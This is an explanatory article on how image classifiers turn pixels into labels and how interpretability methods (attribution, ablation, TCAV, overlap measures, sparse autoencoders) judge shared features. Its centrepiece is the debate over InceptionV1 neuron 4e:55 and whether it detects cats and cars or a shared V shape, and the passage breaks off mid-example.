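# Do Different Images Activate the Same Internal Features, and What Does That Say About a Classifier?

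## How a classifier gets from an image to internal features to a label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "car" or "zebra". Most classifiers today are neural networks, in which a training process, not a programmer, sets the numerical weights that turn pixels into a label. Between the picture and the label, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks learn and how they produce their outputs, call some of these numbers, or combinations of them, features. They try to find out which pictures give a feature a large value and how the feature affects the label.

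The same feature is often active on two pictures that look nothing alike. The classifier can still label both correctly, because each label also depends on the other active features and on the weights that follow. In other cases, the shared feature causes the classifier to confuse the two pictures.

### From pixels to logits

A network computes in layers, each taking the output of earlier layers as input. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each unit in a layer slides a small grid of weights across the picture (or the previous layer's output) and computes a weighted sum at every position. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that picture.

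Towards the end, many convolutional networks average each unit's activations over all positions, which leaves one number per unit. A last linear layer turns this list of numbers into logits, one for each class. A logit is the score a classifier gives a class before it turns the scores into probabilities. For any class,

logit = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where the a's are the activations, the w's are that class's weights and b is a constant. To get probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves every probability where it was. Only the gaps between logits count.

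### Neurons, directions and dictionary units

The word "feature" can refer to a neuron, a direction or a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A neuron is one unit in one layer. A direction is a weighted sum of neuron activations, with weights chosen by the analyst. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the classifier's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

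*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, in which a feature's activation must both predict a concept and causally affect what the model does with that concept. The looser usage, in which a feature is any internal quantity that someone takes as a unit of analysis, is more convenient when the causal role is itself in question.

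Analysts look beyond individual neurons because many are hard to interpret. A polysemantic neuron responds to inputs that seem unrelated to the observer; a well-known one fired for both cat faces and car fronts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) emphasizes "unrelated", so a neuron that fires for a dozen breeds of dog would not qualify. Whether a neuron seems polysemantic also depends on human vocabulary. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts with no natural description in words, and a neuron that looks polysemantic could in principle be responding to one of those.

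The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features overlap. The features then lie along directions that are not at right angles, so measuring one also picks up a little of the others. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes the measured value as the feature's true value plus, for every other active feature, that feature's value times the inner product of the two directions. Suppose two neurons store five features as evenly spaced directions in a plane. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of about 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a measured value of about 0.31 for each neighbour, even though neither neighbour is in the image. This works as long as few features are active at once.

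Researchers have not settled how far real classifiers work this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that polysemantic neurons form in a small artificial network built to study them, and that InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more of them in its later layers. The paper presents the detailed geometry as much less certain to carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also form in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

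### Active, contributing, or deciding between labels

Two images share a feature if its activation exceeds a stated threshold on both. This does not show whether the feature contributes to the label's logit, or whether it helps the classifier choose that label over another.

A made-up classifier has two classes, cat and car, and three features: V-shape (a V-shaped outline), fur and wheel. The weights for these features, in that order, are (1, 2, −1) for cat and (1, −1, 2) for car, and the constants are zero. A picture of a cat has activations (2, 3, 0), and a picture of a car has (2, 0, 3). For the cat picture, the weighted sum is 1×2 + 2×3 + (−1)×0 = 8 for the cat class and 1×2 + (−1)×3 + 2×0 = −1 for the car class.

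| Feature | Activation | Adds to cat logit | Adds to car logit | Cat minus car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-shape | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fur | 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| Wheel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | −1 | 9 |

The car picture gives the reverse, with logits of 8 for car and −1 for cat. V-shape is active on both pictures and adds 2 to both logits each time, so it doesn't help separate the classes. In general, a feature changes the gap between two classes' logits by its activation times the difference between its weights for those classes, and for V-shape that difference is zero.

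Ablation, which means removing a feature or image region and measuring how the output changes, is another way to get the same answer. Setting V-shape to zero in the cat picture lowers the logits to 6 and −3, but the gap between them is still 9. Setting fur to zero instead makes both logits 2, which leaves no gap.

Sharing causes confusion in this last case. A picture with activations (2, 0, 0), perhaps a line drawing or a badly cropped photograph, scores 2 for cat and 2 for car, so the classifier has no basis for choosing. A faint trace of wheel, with an activation of 0.5, is enough to break the tie. The logits become 1.5 for cat and 3 for car, giving car a probability of 82%. An analyst who looked only at the car logit would credit V-shape with 2 of its 3 points, but V-shape adds 2 to both logits, so the decision came entirely from the trace of wheel.

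Whether a feature helps decide the label also depends on which classes are being compared. If the classifier had another class, "lake", with a weight of zero on V-shape, V-shape would put both cat and car 2 points ahead of lake. The feature would therefore help distinguish either one from a lake, even though it doesn't help distinguish cats from cars.

### Attribution in deeper layers

An attribution is an estimate of how much a feature or pixel contributed to a given output. In a linear last layer, a feature's contribution to a logit is exactly its activation times the weight connecting them. In earlier layers, no single weight connects a feature to a logit, because the feature affects the logit through several later layers and their nonlinear functions.

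The standard substitute is gradient times activation. The gradient of the logit with respect to a feature is the rate at which the logit changes when the feature's activation changes slightly and everything else in that layer stays fixed. With y for the logit and a for the activation, the attribution is

a × ∂y/∂a.

In the linear last layer, the gradient is the weight, so the formula equals weight times activation. In other layers, the formula only estimates the effect of reducing a to zero, by treating the gradient at the current value of a as constant.

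The slope may well not stay constant. Suppose a later layer responds to fur only up to a ceiling, so that the cat logit is 4 times the fur activation until fur reaches 2 and stays at 8 beyond that. At a fur activation of 3, the slope is zero, so gradient times activation gives fur an attribution of zero, even though ablating fur would cut the logit from 8 to 0. The method can also overestimate fur's effect. If the logit stays at zero until fur passes 2 and then rises by 4 per unit, a fur activation of 3 yields a logit of 4 but an attribution of 3 × 4 = 12, three times what ablation would remove.

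Zhao therefore uses large attributions to choose candidates for ablation or for patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. He also prefers to explain the difference between two logits, which in a classifier means finding what favoured one label over the other. Attribution on the cat logit minus the car logit would have correctly given V-shape a score of zero.

Ablation also has weaknesses. Setting one feature to zero while leaving the rest in place can produce a combination of activations that no real picture would, and later layers may then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the feature. Ablation can also make redundant features look unimportant, because if either of two features is enough for the label, removing only one changes nothing. Zhao advises repeating the intervention over many inputs and comparing the result with controls. Even so, ablation measures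 the actual effect of removing a feature, which the gradient only estimates.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

With the methods described so far, we start from a feature and try to find out what it does. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) started from a human concept and looked for the matching direction. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), works on a trained network without altering it.

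To test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", an analyst runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and records the activations in one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side, is called the concept activation vector. This direction serves as the network's "stripes" feature in that layer.

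Next comes the directional derivative. For each zebra picture the analyst computes how fast the zebra logit would rise if the layer's activations moved a tiny step in the stripes direction:

S = (gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations) · (stripes direction of length 1).

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores 1.

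Any set of pictures, even an arbitrary one, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. For example, in one middle layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" always ranked first.

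A high TCAV score is evidence that a concept pushes a class's logit up, but the concept may push a rival class's logit up just as much. In the cat and car example, if V-shape itself is the concept direction in the last layer, the derivatives of the cat and car logits are both 1 for every picture, so V-shape gets a perfect score for both classes. Fur scores 1 for cat and 0 for car. Kim and colleagues offer a relative version of TCAV, but it compares concepts, such as striped and dotted, rather than classes.

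The score also doesn't depend on the concept being active. S describes what would happen if the activations moved towards stripes, so an image of a zebra in deep shade with no visible stripes can count towards the total. S is still a local estimate from a gradient, and Barez and colleagues place concept vectors among the methods that generally give no causal evidence unless someone also intervenes on the direction.

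### Measuring how much two images share

Features shared by several classes are not unusual. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes one SAE feature that fires mostly for different species of gull, and another that responds to a head-and-throat attribute across much more diverse classes. Researchers commonly use two numerical measures of the overall similarity between two images.

The overlap between two pictures is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one (the Jaccard index). With a threshold of zero, the cat picture's active features are V-shape and fur, the car picture's are V-shape and wheel, and the overlap is 1/3. At a threshold of 2.5, V-shape drops out of both sets and the overlap falls to 0, so an overlap means little unless the threshold is reported with it. At a threshold of 4, both sets are empty. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse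 Autoencoders* (2026) leaves the overlap undefined in this case, while *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) sets it to 1.

The other measure, cosine similarity, needs no threshold. It is the sum of the products of matching activations in the two lists, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. For the cat and the car, the products sum to 2 × 2 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 4 and each vector has length √13, so the similarity is 4/13, or about 0.31. Cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of the activations, so a washed-out cat photograph that halved every activation would have a similarity of 1 with the original, though some of its features might fall below a threshold.

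Neither number means much without a baseline. In the example, each picture activates two of the three features, so any two pictures must share at least one, and their overlap can't be lower than 1/3. In large dictionaries of rare features, chance overlap is so low that even a small overlap can be meaningful. The index can also compare two features by the pictures that activate them. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of pictures would overlap by about 0.005 by chance, so an overlap of 0.05 would be ten times the chance level, even though it looks negligible. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates chance overlap by drawing 20 random sets of the same size for each feature and measuring how much overlap they produce. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms* subtracts the average overlap between members of different groups from the average overlap within a group. For cats and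 cars, this means comparing the overlap between a cat picture and a car picture with the overlap between two cat pictures to see whether it is lower.

Duplicate features also distort the count. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) applies the index to pairs of related features in an SAE for CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. About 1,700 features had an overlap above 0.5 with their most closely related feature, which makes them potentially redundant. Two pictures that activate both features in such a pair appear to share two features when they may share only one.

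Overlap is a practical tool when used with care. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) uses it to find the six pictures in a ten-breed test set whose active features best match those of a given dog picture. But neither measure accounts for the weights that come next, so neither can predict whether the classifier will confuse two pictures. For example, pictures with activations (2, 0.5, 0) and (2, 0, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but the classifier above labels one a cat and the other a car, each by a margin of 1.5.

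### Where the evidence lies, and which feature it activates

The most familiar explanation of a classifier's output is a heatmap laid over the image that is bright where the pixels influenced the label. A saliency map, one common kind, shows the gradient of the logit with respect to each pixel. A class activation map is another kind. It is made by taking a map of where each late feature was active, multiplying it by the class's weight for that feature, and adding the weighted maps together.

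Adding the maps together hides which features contributed. If the region around a cat's ears activates V-shape at 2, it contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the cat logit. If the same region activated fur at 1 instead, it would contribute 1 × 2 = 2, and the heatmap for "cat" would be equally bright there. The contributions to the car logit would differ, at +2 for V-shape and −1 for fur. Pixel gradients also hide which features contributed, because each one sums the influence of its pixel along every path through every feature. Barez and colleagues point out that saliency maps can highlight influential regions without revealing how the model represents them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly distinguishes scoring pixels from asking whether a concept such as "glass" or "paper" mattered. Feature-level attribution assigns contributions to internal features instead of pixels, so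 it keeps the terms of the sum separate.

People can also misread a heatmap when judging which part of a picture a network relied on. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption matched the contents. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to get an approximate ground truth for whether each network relied on the image or the caption. They showed saliency maps to 50 online workers and asked how important the image and the caption had each been. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV scores from the same networks closely followed the approximate ground truth. The experiment covered only two kinds of saliency map and three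 classes, so it provides little evidence about heatmaps in general, but the workers' task was easy because the caption and the object were in different parts of the picture. A heatmap can't distinguish two features that respond to the same patch of pixels.

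## The neuron that fired for cat faces and car fronts

The best-known polysemantic neuron in image classification responds strongly to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It is unit 55 in layer mixed4e (4e:55 for short) of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google built in 2014 (also called GoogLeNet). InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. The neuron is fairly late in the network, with two more blocks of layers between it and the logits.

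For six years, interpretability researchers treated neuron 4e:55 as the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. In October 2026, one of the people who had made it famous argued that he and his colleagues had misread it, and that cats' faces and car fronts both activate it because both contain a V shape. Everyone agrees that both kinds of picture activate the neuron, but there is disagreement about whether the pictures have something in common that explains it.

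### Photographs and synthesized images

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. After thousands of hours of this work, they came to believe that a typical neuron detects something a person can understand, such as a curve, a wheel or a dog's head. They presented neuron 4e:55, which fires for both cat faces and car fronts, as an exception.

Their evidence came from dataset examples, which are ImageNet pictures that activate the neuron strongly, and from feature visualization, which synthesizes an image to activate it. To synthesize the image, a program typically starts from random noise, computes how a slight change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats this many times.

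Dataset examples and synthesized images cover each other's weaknesses. A photograph of a cat's face contains ears, whiskers, fur and perhaps a sofa, so a strong response to it doesn't reveal which of these mattered. The program that synthesizes an image adds only what raises the activation. But a synthesized image can miss a second kind of picture that activates the neuron, which dataset examples can reveal.

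The examples for neuron 4e:55 were cats' faces, fronts of cars and cats' legs. The synthesized images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not responding to "some subtle shared feature" of these images.

The InceptionV1 neuron that fires for cat faces and car fronts is called polysemantic because it responds to unrelated things. Another InceptionV1 neuron fires for dogs' heads whether they face left or right. Both neurons are multifaceted, meaning that they respond to several distinct cases, but the dog neuron's cases obviously belong together.

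Polysemantic neurons were a serious obstacle for this research programme, which aimed to read a network's computation from the weights between its neurons. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which an analyst can't consider separately.

Olah and colleagues reported less evidence about 4e:55 than about simpler neurons. To show that certain neurons in the earlier layer mixed3b detect curves, they used dataset examples, feature visualization and five other tests. They drew curves with controlled orientations. They rotated photographs until one curve detector stopped firing and the next one started. They examined the weights coming into the neurons, checked which later neurons used them, and set weights by hand to build replacements that behaved similarly. For 4e:55, they reported only the dataset examples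 and the visualizations. These are good evidence that whiskers and shiny car fronts activate the neuron, but they do little to rule out a shape shared by both, because a synthesized cat's face and a synthesized car front could both contain it.

### A car detector connected to dog neurons

*Zoom In* gave a second example, about where polysemantic neurons come from. InceptionV1 has a neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars. Olah and colleagues read its incoming weights and found that it responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The car neuron fed several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs. The researchers did not find another pure car detector in that layer.

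*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* argued that the network could separate cars from dogs, since it had a neuron for cars alone, yet it mixed the two one layer later. The paper called this superposition, and the superposition hypothesis in interpretability research began with this circuit. Mixing saves neurons, and a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as they rarely appear in the same picture.

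A small made-up circuit shows how this could work. Suppose three neurons each detect one breed of dog, with an activation of 3 for that breed and 0 for the others, and suppose a car activates all three at 2. A later neuron computes

car = ReLU(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − 4),

where the d's are the three dog neurons' activations. For a car, the sum is 6 and the later neuron's activation is 2. For a single dog, the sum is only 3, so the later neuron stays at 0. No neuron in the middle layer stands for cars, but the network hasn't lost the car. A dog standing next to a car would raise the sum to 9 and the car reading to 5, which is why the scheme needs the two to appear together only rarely.

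In this scheme, the car signal enters the dog neurons, and a later neuron picks out the combination. The 2020 essay showed the first step. It suggested the second as the likely reason for the arrangement, but did not show a neuron that did it.

The two exhibits also support different claims. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, describes three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, the features lie at right angles to one another but don't line up with individual neurons, so one neuron responds to several of them. The other two drop the assumption that features are directions, or that the network has separate features at all. So even if 4e:55 responds to unrelated features, that would not show that InceptionV1 had more features to represent than neurons.

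### The V-shape reading

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 15, 2026), Cammarata, who had since joined the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew his support for both 2020 interpretations. He argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that its neurons had looked incoherent because the tools were weak, the architecture made the later layers learn badly, and researchers habitually described neurons with nouns.

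In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of changing his mind about neuron 4e:55. Cammarata had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times before he opened it and first spent a few seconds wondering what single thing they might show. He decided almost at once that it was a V. A cat's face tapers from the ears to the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a similar point.

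If the neuron detects a V, it should also fire for V-shaped things that are neither cats nor cars. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces. Both articles report that rounded shapes lower the neuron's activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

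These examples are the best evidence for the new reading, because the older view predicted something different. The LessWrong explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* describes how to test whether a cat-and-car neuron represents one property. If the property were sleekness, for instance, pictures of snakes and ferrets should also activate the neuron. It reports that researchers had run such experiments and found that these neurons respond only to cats and cars, a description that does not fit a neuron that fires for a pool table.

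The examples still leave room for doubt. ImageNet has classes for bullet trains, pool tables, red foxes, dobermanns and snails, so the network learned labels for most of these subjects. A defender of the old reading could reply that the neuron has five functions instead of two. Flames are better evidence for Cammarata's case, because fire is not an ImageNet class.

What counts as a V is also a matter of judgement. A dobermann has a wedge-shaped head and often pointed ears, so an analyst who had found that dobermanns activate the neuron might have listed them as further support. The neuron's lack of response to dobermanns would be informative only if someone measured each animal's outline before looking at the activations. None of these three accounts mentions the furry legs from 2020, which also need an explanation.

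Cammarata later moderated the original claim, quoted by thezvi, that 4e:55 is "not a cat and car neuron". Head Topics reports that a revision of October 30 clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they have in common. The revised wording is compatible with a neuron that responds to a V, responds more to a V with whiskers or a radiator grille, and responds a little to whiskers alone.

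He also generalized from 4e:55. In another passage that thezvi quotes, he counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose common to cars, dogs and other objects. If he is right, neurons that cut across object categories are a normal part of how this network represents images, and many researchers overlooked them because they sorted the dataset examples by object name.

### The rereading of the car circuit

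In 2020, Cammarata and Chris Olah assumed that the network in the second exhibit used superposition, storing car information among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now objects that "nothing reads that combination" and attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one.

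If his claim is right, no later neuron in the made-up circuit above adds d₁, d₂ and d₃ to recover the car. The car signal would still enter the dog neurons, as observed in 2020, but perhaps because some of them are really his pose neurons. A neuron that detects a pose dogs and cars can both take would receive positive weights from a car detector and dog detectors. An analyst who saw mostly dogs among its dataset examples might well label it a dog neuron and conclude that the car signal didn't belong there.

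Failing to find a later neuron that uses the car signal is weaker evidence than finding one. A neuron with clear positive weights from exactly the right set of dog neurons would have been easy to recognize, but the network could also recover the car signal through many neurons that each contribute a little, and inspecting neurons one at a time could miss this. An ablation would test this more directly by removing the car signal from the dog neurons, without changing their response to dogs, and measuring whether the logits for car classes fall. If they didn't fall, the network either wasn't using that signal or had another copy of it.

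### Recursive generalization

The V shape explains how two subjects can share a neuron when they look alike in some respect. Cammarata's second explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, covers neurons whose subjects may have nothing in common. During training, a neuron starts responding to something closely related to what it already detects, then to something related to that.

Cammarata illustrates this with a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but a person who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would find them unrelated. He traces the idea to a neglected passage in a 2021 paper he contributed to, about neurons that respond to photographs and text.

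Under superposition, a network puts things on the same neuron because they are unrelated and seldom appear together. Many other combinations would work equally well, so an analyst can learn almost nothing from the particular one. Recursive generalization predicts instead that a chain of similarities connects the things on one neuron, so the combination can help an analyst understand how the network compares pictures.

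One could train the same architecture many times from random starting weights and see which features repeatedly share a neuron. Similarity would be the better explanation if cat faces kept sharing neurons with car fronts and foxes, and hardly ever with bananas, while superposition would be the better explanation if the features sharing neurons with cat faces changed at random from one run to the next.

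Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find through training. He reports that they came to respond to new things that were reasonably related to what they already detected. This is evidence about how neurons of this kind develop, but the retrained network has different weights and neurons, so his findings do not show how 4e:55 came to respond to both cats and cars.

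Cammarata also trained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He calls 99–100% of the neurons in the modified network's last layer easily interpretable, though the network's size and training data were the same. He trained versions across a 300-fold range in size and found all of them broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

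The range of network sizes is a good test of superposition. If networks combine unrelated features because they have too few neurons, the smallest networks should have the most arbitrary combinations. Cammarata reports that they had broader categories instead. The comparison with the original network also weakens the idea that having more features than neurons makes superposition unavoidable, since the modified network had no more neurons than the original.

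However, this result depends on what "easily interpretable" means. The researchers who first judged the last layer had worse tools and looked for objects they could name, while the new judgment comes from a researcher who accepts poses, outlines and chains of related meanings. Some of the jump from almost none to almost all could reflect this change in standards. Having raters judge neurons from both networks, without knowing which network each came from, would separate the effect of the standards from the effect of the modified network. Interpretable neurons in the modified network also don't show that 4e:55 is interpretable. By Cammarata's own account, the original architecture damaged the later layers, so some neurons there could well be incoherent.

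### One shape or two jobs

The pool table and the bullet train differ from cats in colour, texture, background and size as well as outline. The most direct test would change only the shape, as Olah and colleagues did with drawn curves. The two readings make different predictions for such images.

| Test image | One shared shape | Two unrelated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A bare V on a plain background | Strong response | Little or no response |
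| A cat's face with its outline rounded off and its eyes and whiskers unchanged | Weak response | Strong response |
| A car front with its pointed outline squared off and its shine unchanged | Weak response | Strong response |

The results could also fall between the two columns. Suppose a made-up neuron computes

activation = 2 × V + whiskers + chrome,

where each quantity is 1 if the picture contains it and 0 if it does not. A cat's face and a car front both score 3. A bare V scores 2, and so does a pool table's corner, while a cat's face with a rounded outline scores 1. The neuron would have a shared shape and also a preference for cats and cars.

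This neuron would have produced the evidence on both sides of the dispute. The pictures with the highest activations would all show cats and cars. Feature visualization would add whiskers and chrome, since each raises the activation by 1, and the resulting images would look like parts of cats and cars. Pool tables would appear further down the ranking. Cammarata's revised wording describes a neuron much like this one.

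A second test is to examine the neuron's incoming weights, which doesn't depend on choosing the right pictures. If 4e:55 detects a V, it should have positive weights from earlier neurons that detect slanted edges and corners, at positions that together form a V, and negative weights from neurons that detect round shapes. If it detects cats and cars separately, it should have one group of weights from detectors of cat parts, such as eyes and fur, and another from detectors of car parts, such as headlights. The weights could be hard to interpret, because neurons in the preceding layer may also respond to poses or to several objects.

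The outgoing weights show what the network does with the signal. If later neurons use 4e:55 as a V detector, neurons for foxes and bullet trains should have positive weights on it, as should neurons for cats and cars. If they use it as a compressed representation of cats and cars, some of them should combine it with other neurons to detect cats alone, much as in the made-up car circuit.

The reported evidence for 4e:55 consists of dataset examples, feature visualizations and the wider set of objects that Cammarata identified. The articles by Head Topics, IBTimes UK and Hindustan Times don't mention tests with drawings that vary only the shape, or an analysis of the neuron's incoming or outgoing weights. The closest they come is Cammarata's statement that rounded shapes inhibit the neuron. In *Zoom In*, "inhibit" meant that one neuron has a negative weight on another, so if Cammarata used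 the word in that sense, he was describing incoming weights. If he meant only that pictures of round things lower the activation, this evidence also comes from pictures. The connections of the car circuit have been examined more fully, because the 2020 essay described those into the dog neurons and Cammarata looked for neurons that take input from the dog neurons.

Another problem is that people are good at finding a common theme after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic review of the essay, imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The list looks random until the reader learns that Italy makes or grows everything on it. The review uses the example to show how a neuron could have a hidden theme, but the example also shows that a determined person could find a theme in almost any list.

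In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) explain why this calls for a control. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

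People might find a theme like the V shape in any grid of images after a few seconds of thought. To test this, researchers could mix pictures from two unrelated neurons into one grid and ask people to name the single thing it shows. If people confidently named a shape there too, the V would be less impressive. They could then use their proposed shapes to predict the neuron's response to new pictures, which should work well only if the theme is real.

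### What sparse autoencoders split apart

Sparse autoencoders give some support to the older view of InceptionV1. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained them on five early layers of the network and found features that individual neurons didn't show, including curve detectors for orientations that no known neuron covered. Some neurons also split into several more specific features.

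The clearest case was a neuron in mixed3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented its activity mainly with three features, one for each curve and one for both together. Gorton suspected that the double detector was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with larger penalties on total feature activation. As the penalty rose, the double detector became weaker and the single detectors became stronger.

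This trend may appear because the network computes the two curves separately and a stronger penalty brings the SAE closer to that computation. But it may also come from the penalty itself, which favors descriptions with less total activation. When a picture contains one curve, using a single-curve feature alone takes less total activation than combining it with a double-curve feature, whichever description better matches the network's computation. Choosing between these explanations would require checking whether later neurons in InceptionV1 respond differently to the two curves, which they could do only with input from other neurons in the layer.

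Since both features are curves, Cammarata could describe this neuron as having two related jobs, which his account allows. Gorton's other examples vary in how well they fit that description. A boundary detector that preferred fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one, which looks like a category and its special case. Another neuron, in layer conv2d1, split into detectors for brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrast and complex stripe-like patterns. That is closer to a mixture, although all are basic properties of a small patch of an image.

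None of this work settles the case of 4e:55, which is in a later layer. Gorton trained an SAE on that layer, mixed4e, in a preliminary side experiment, but reported only how its features were distributed across the layer's parallel branches. Gorton also presented the paper as a very early report and did not try to show systematically that its examples were typical.

An SAE could still help show what 4e:55 detects. If the features that contribute most to the neuron were outlines found in pictures of many objects, that would support the idea that it detects V shapes. Separate features for cats' faces and car fronts would suggest that it detects two different things, but not decisively. Gorton's SAE separated a fur-specific boundary detector from a general one, so an SAE might also divide a real V detector into Vs on cats and Vs on cars.

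Besides detecting one shared shape or two unrelated things, a neuron can respond to different-looking images because they have the same label. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront, which share a label in the training data but no common outline. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* also uses their term, "multi-faceted neurons", for neurons that respond to multiple distinct cases.

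A neuron can have one clear role without having one visual trigger. The grocery-store neuron, for example, raises the score for "grocery store" whatever activates it. No ImageNet label covers both cats and cars, so a label can't unify 4e:55's responses in the same way. Their unity would have to come from something in the pictures, such as the V, or from how later neurons use the signal.

### How other researchers responded

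The strongest reactions came from outside interpretability research. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. An observer quoted by thezvi noticed that much of the excitement came from OpenAI staff in other fields, while interpretability researchers, including OpenAI's Leo Gao, called the essay fine. thezvi himself judged the work solid and important but overstated in some ways. Most of the argument was about the essay's figures for neurons in language models, which are the basis for its larger claims.

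Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised the objection most relevant to 4e:55. IBTimes UK reports that he thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. It also reports that he found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

The objection is strong if "one meaning" includes anything that a chain of similarities can connect. "Iy" and "do it yourself" would then count as one meaning, and with enough intermediate steps, a cat and a car might too, even without a V. The share of neurons with one meaning would rise, but that wouldn't help an analyst tell which picture had activated a neuron. An analyst who knows that 4e:55 detects a V can't tell from that whether the V belongs to a cat, a car or a pool table.

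The essay contains a partial answer. Cammarata concedes that his percentages depend on what counts as one thing, but he thinks little in interpretability depends on the exact number. He cares more about why several things share a neuron. An analyst can study the neuron as it is if the network treats those things as similar, but has to train a second network to separate them first if the grouping is arbitrary. The distinction is fair, but it shifts the debate from whether neurons have one meaning to the tests of weights and training history, where the evidence on 4e:55 is thinnest.

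According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also thinks it may be possible to understand part of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. 4e:55 is an example if the V-shape reading is correct, because a group of experts studied it closely and missed its main property for years. Head Topics reports that Nanda also said a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect to form circuits.

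Christopher Potts of Stanford University was harsher. He said the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s report.

Cammarata calls the piece an informal research essay and a working hypothesis. It has not been peer reviewed, and IBTimes UK notes that a technical companion paper is still to come. His employer, Goodfire, has an interest in the conclusion because it sells interpretability, and its work is worth more if neural networks turn out to be easy to interpret. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. But Cammarata is arguing against his own earlier work, and anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can check his claim about 4e:55.

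### How the network tells cats from cars

Whatever 4e:55 detects, InceptionV1 can tell cats from cars even though both activate that neuron. Other neurons respond to fur, whiskers, wheels and windows, and later layers combine their outputs.

V-shape, in the earlier made-up classifier, fed the logits directly and did nothing to separate cats from cars. A shared feature in a middle layer can matter more, because later neurons combine it with others before the logits. Suppose that one later neuron detects cats and another detects cars:

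cat unit = ReLU(p + whiskers − 1)
car unit = ReLU(p + chrome − 1),

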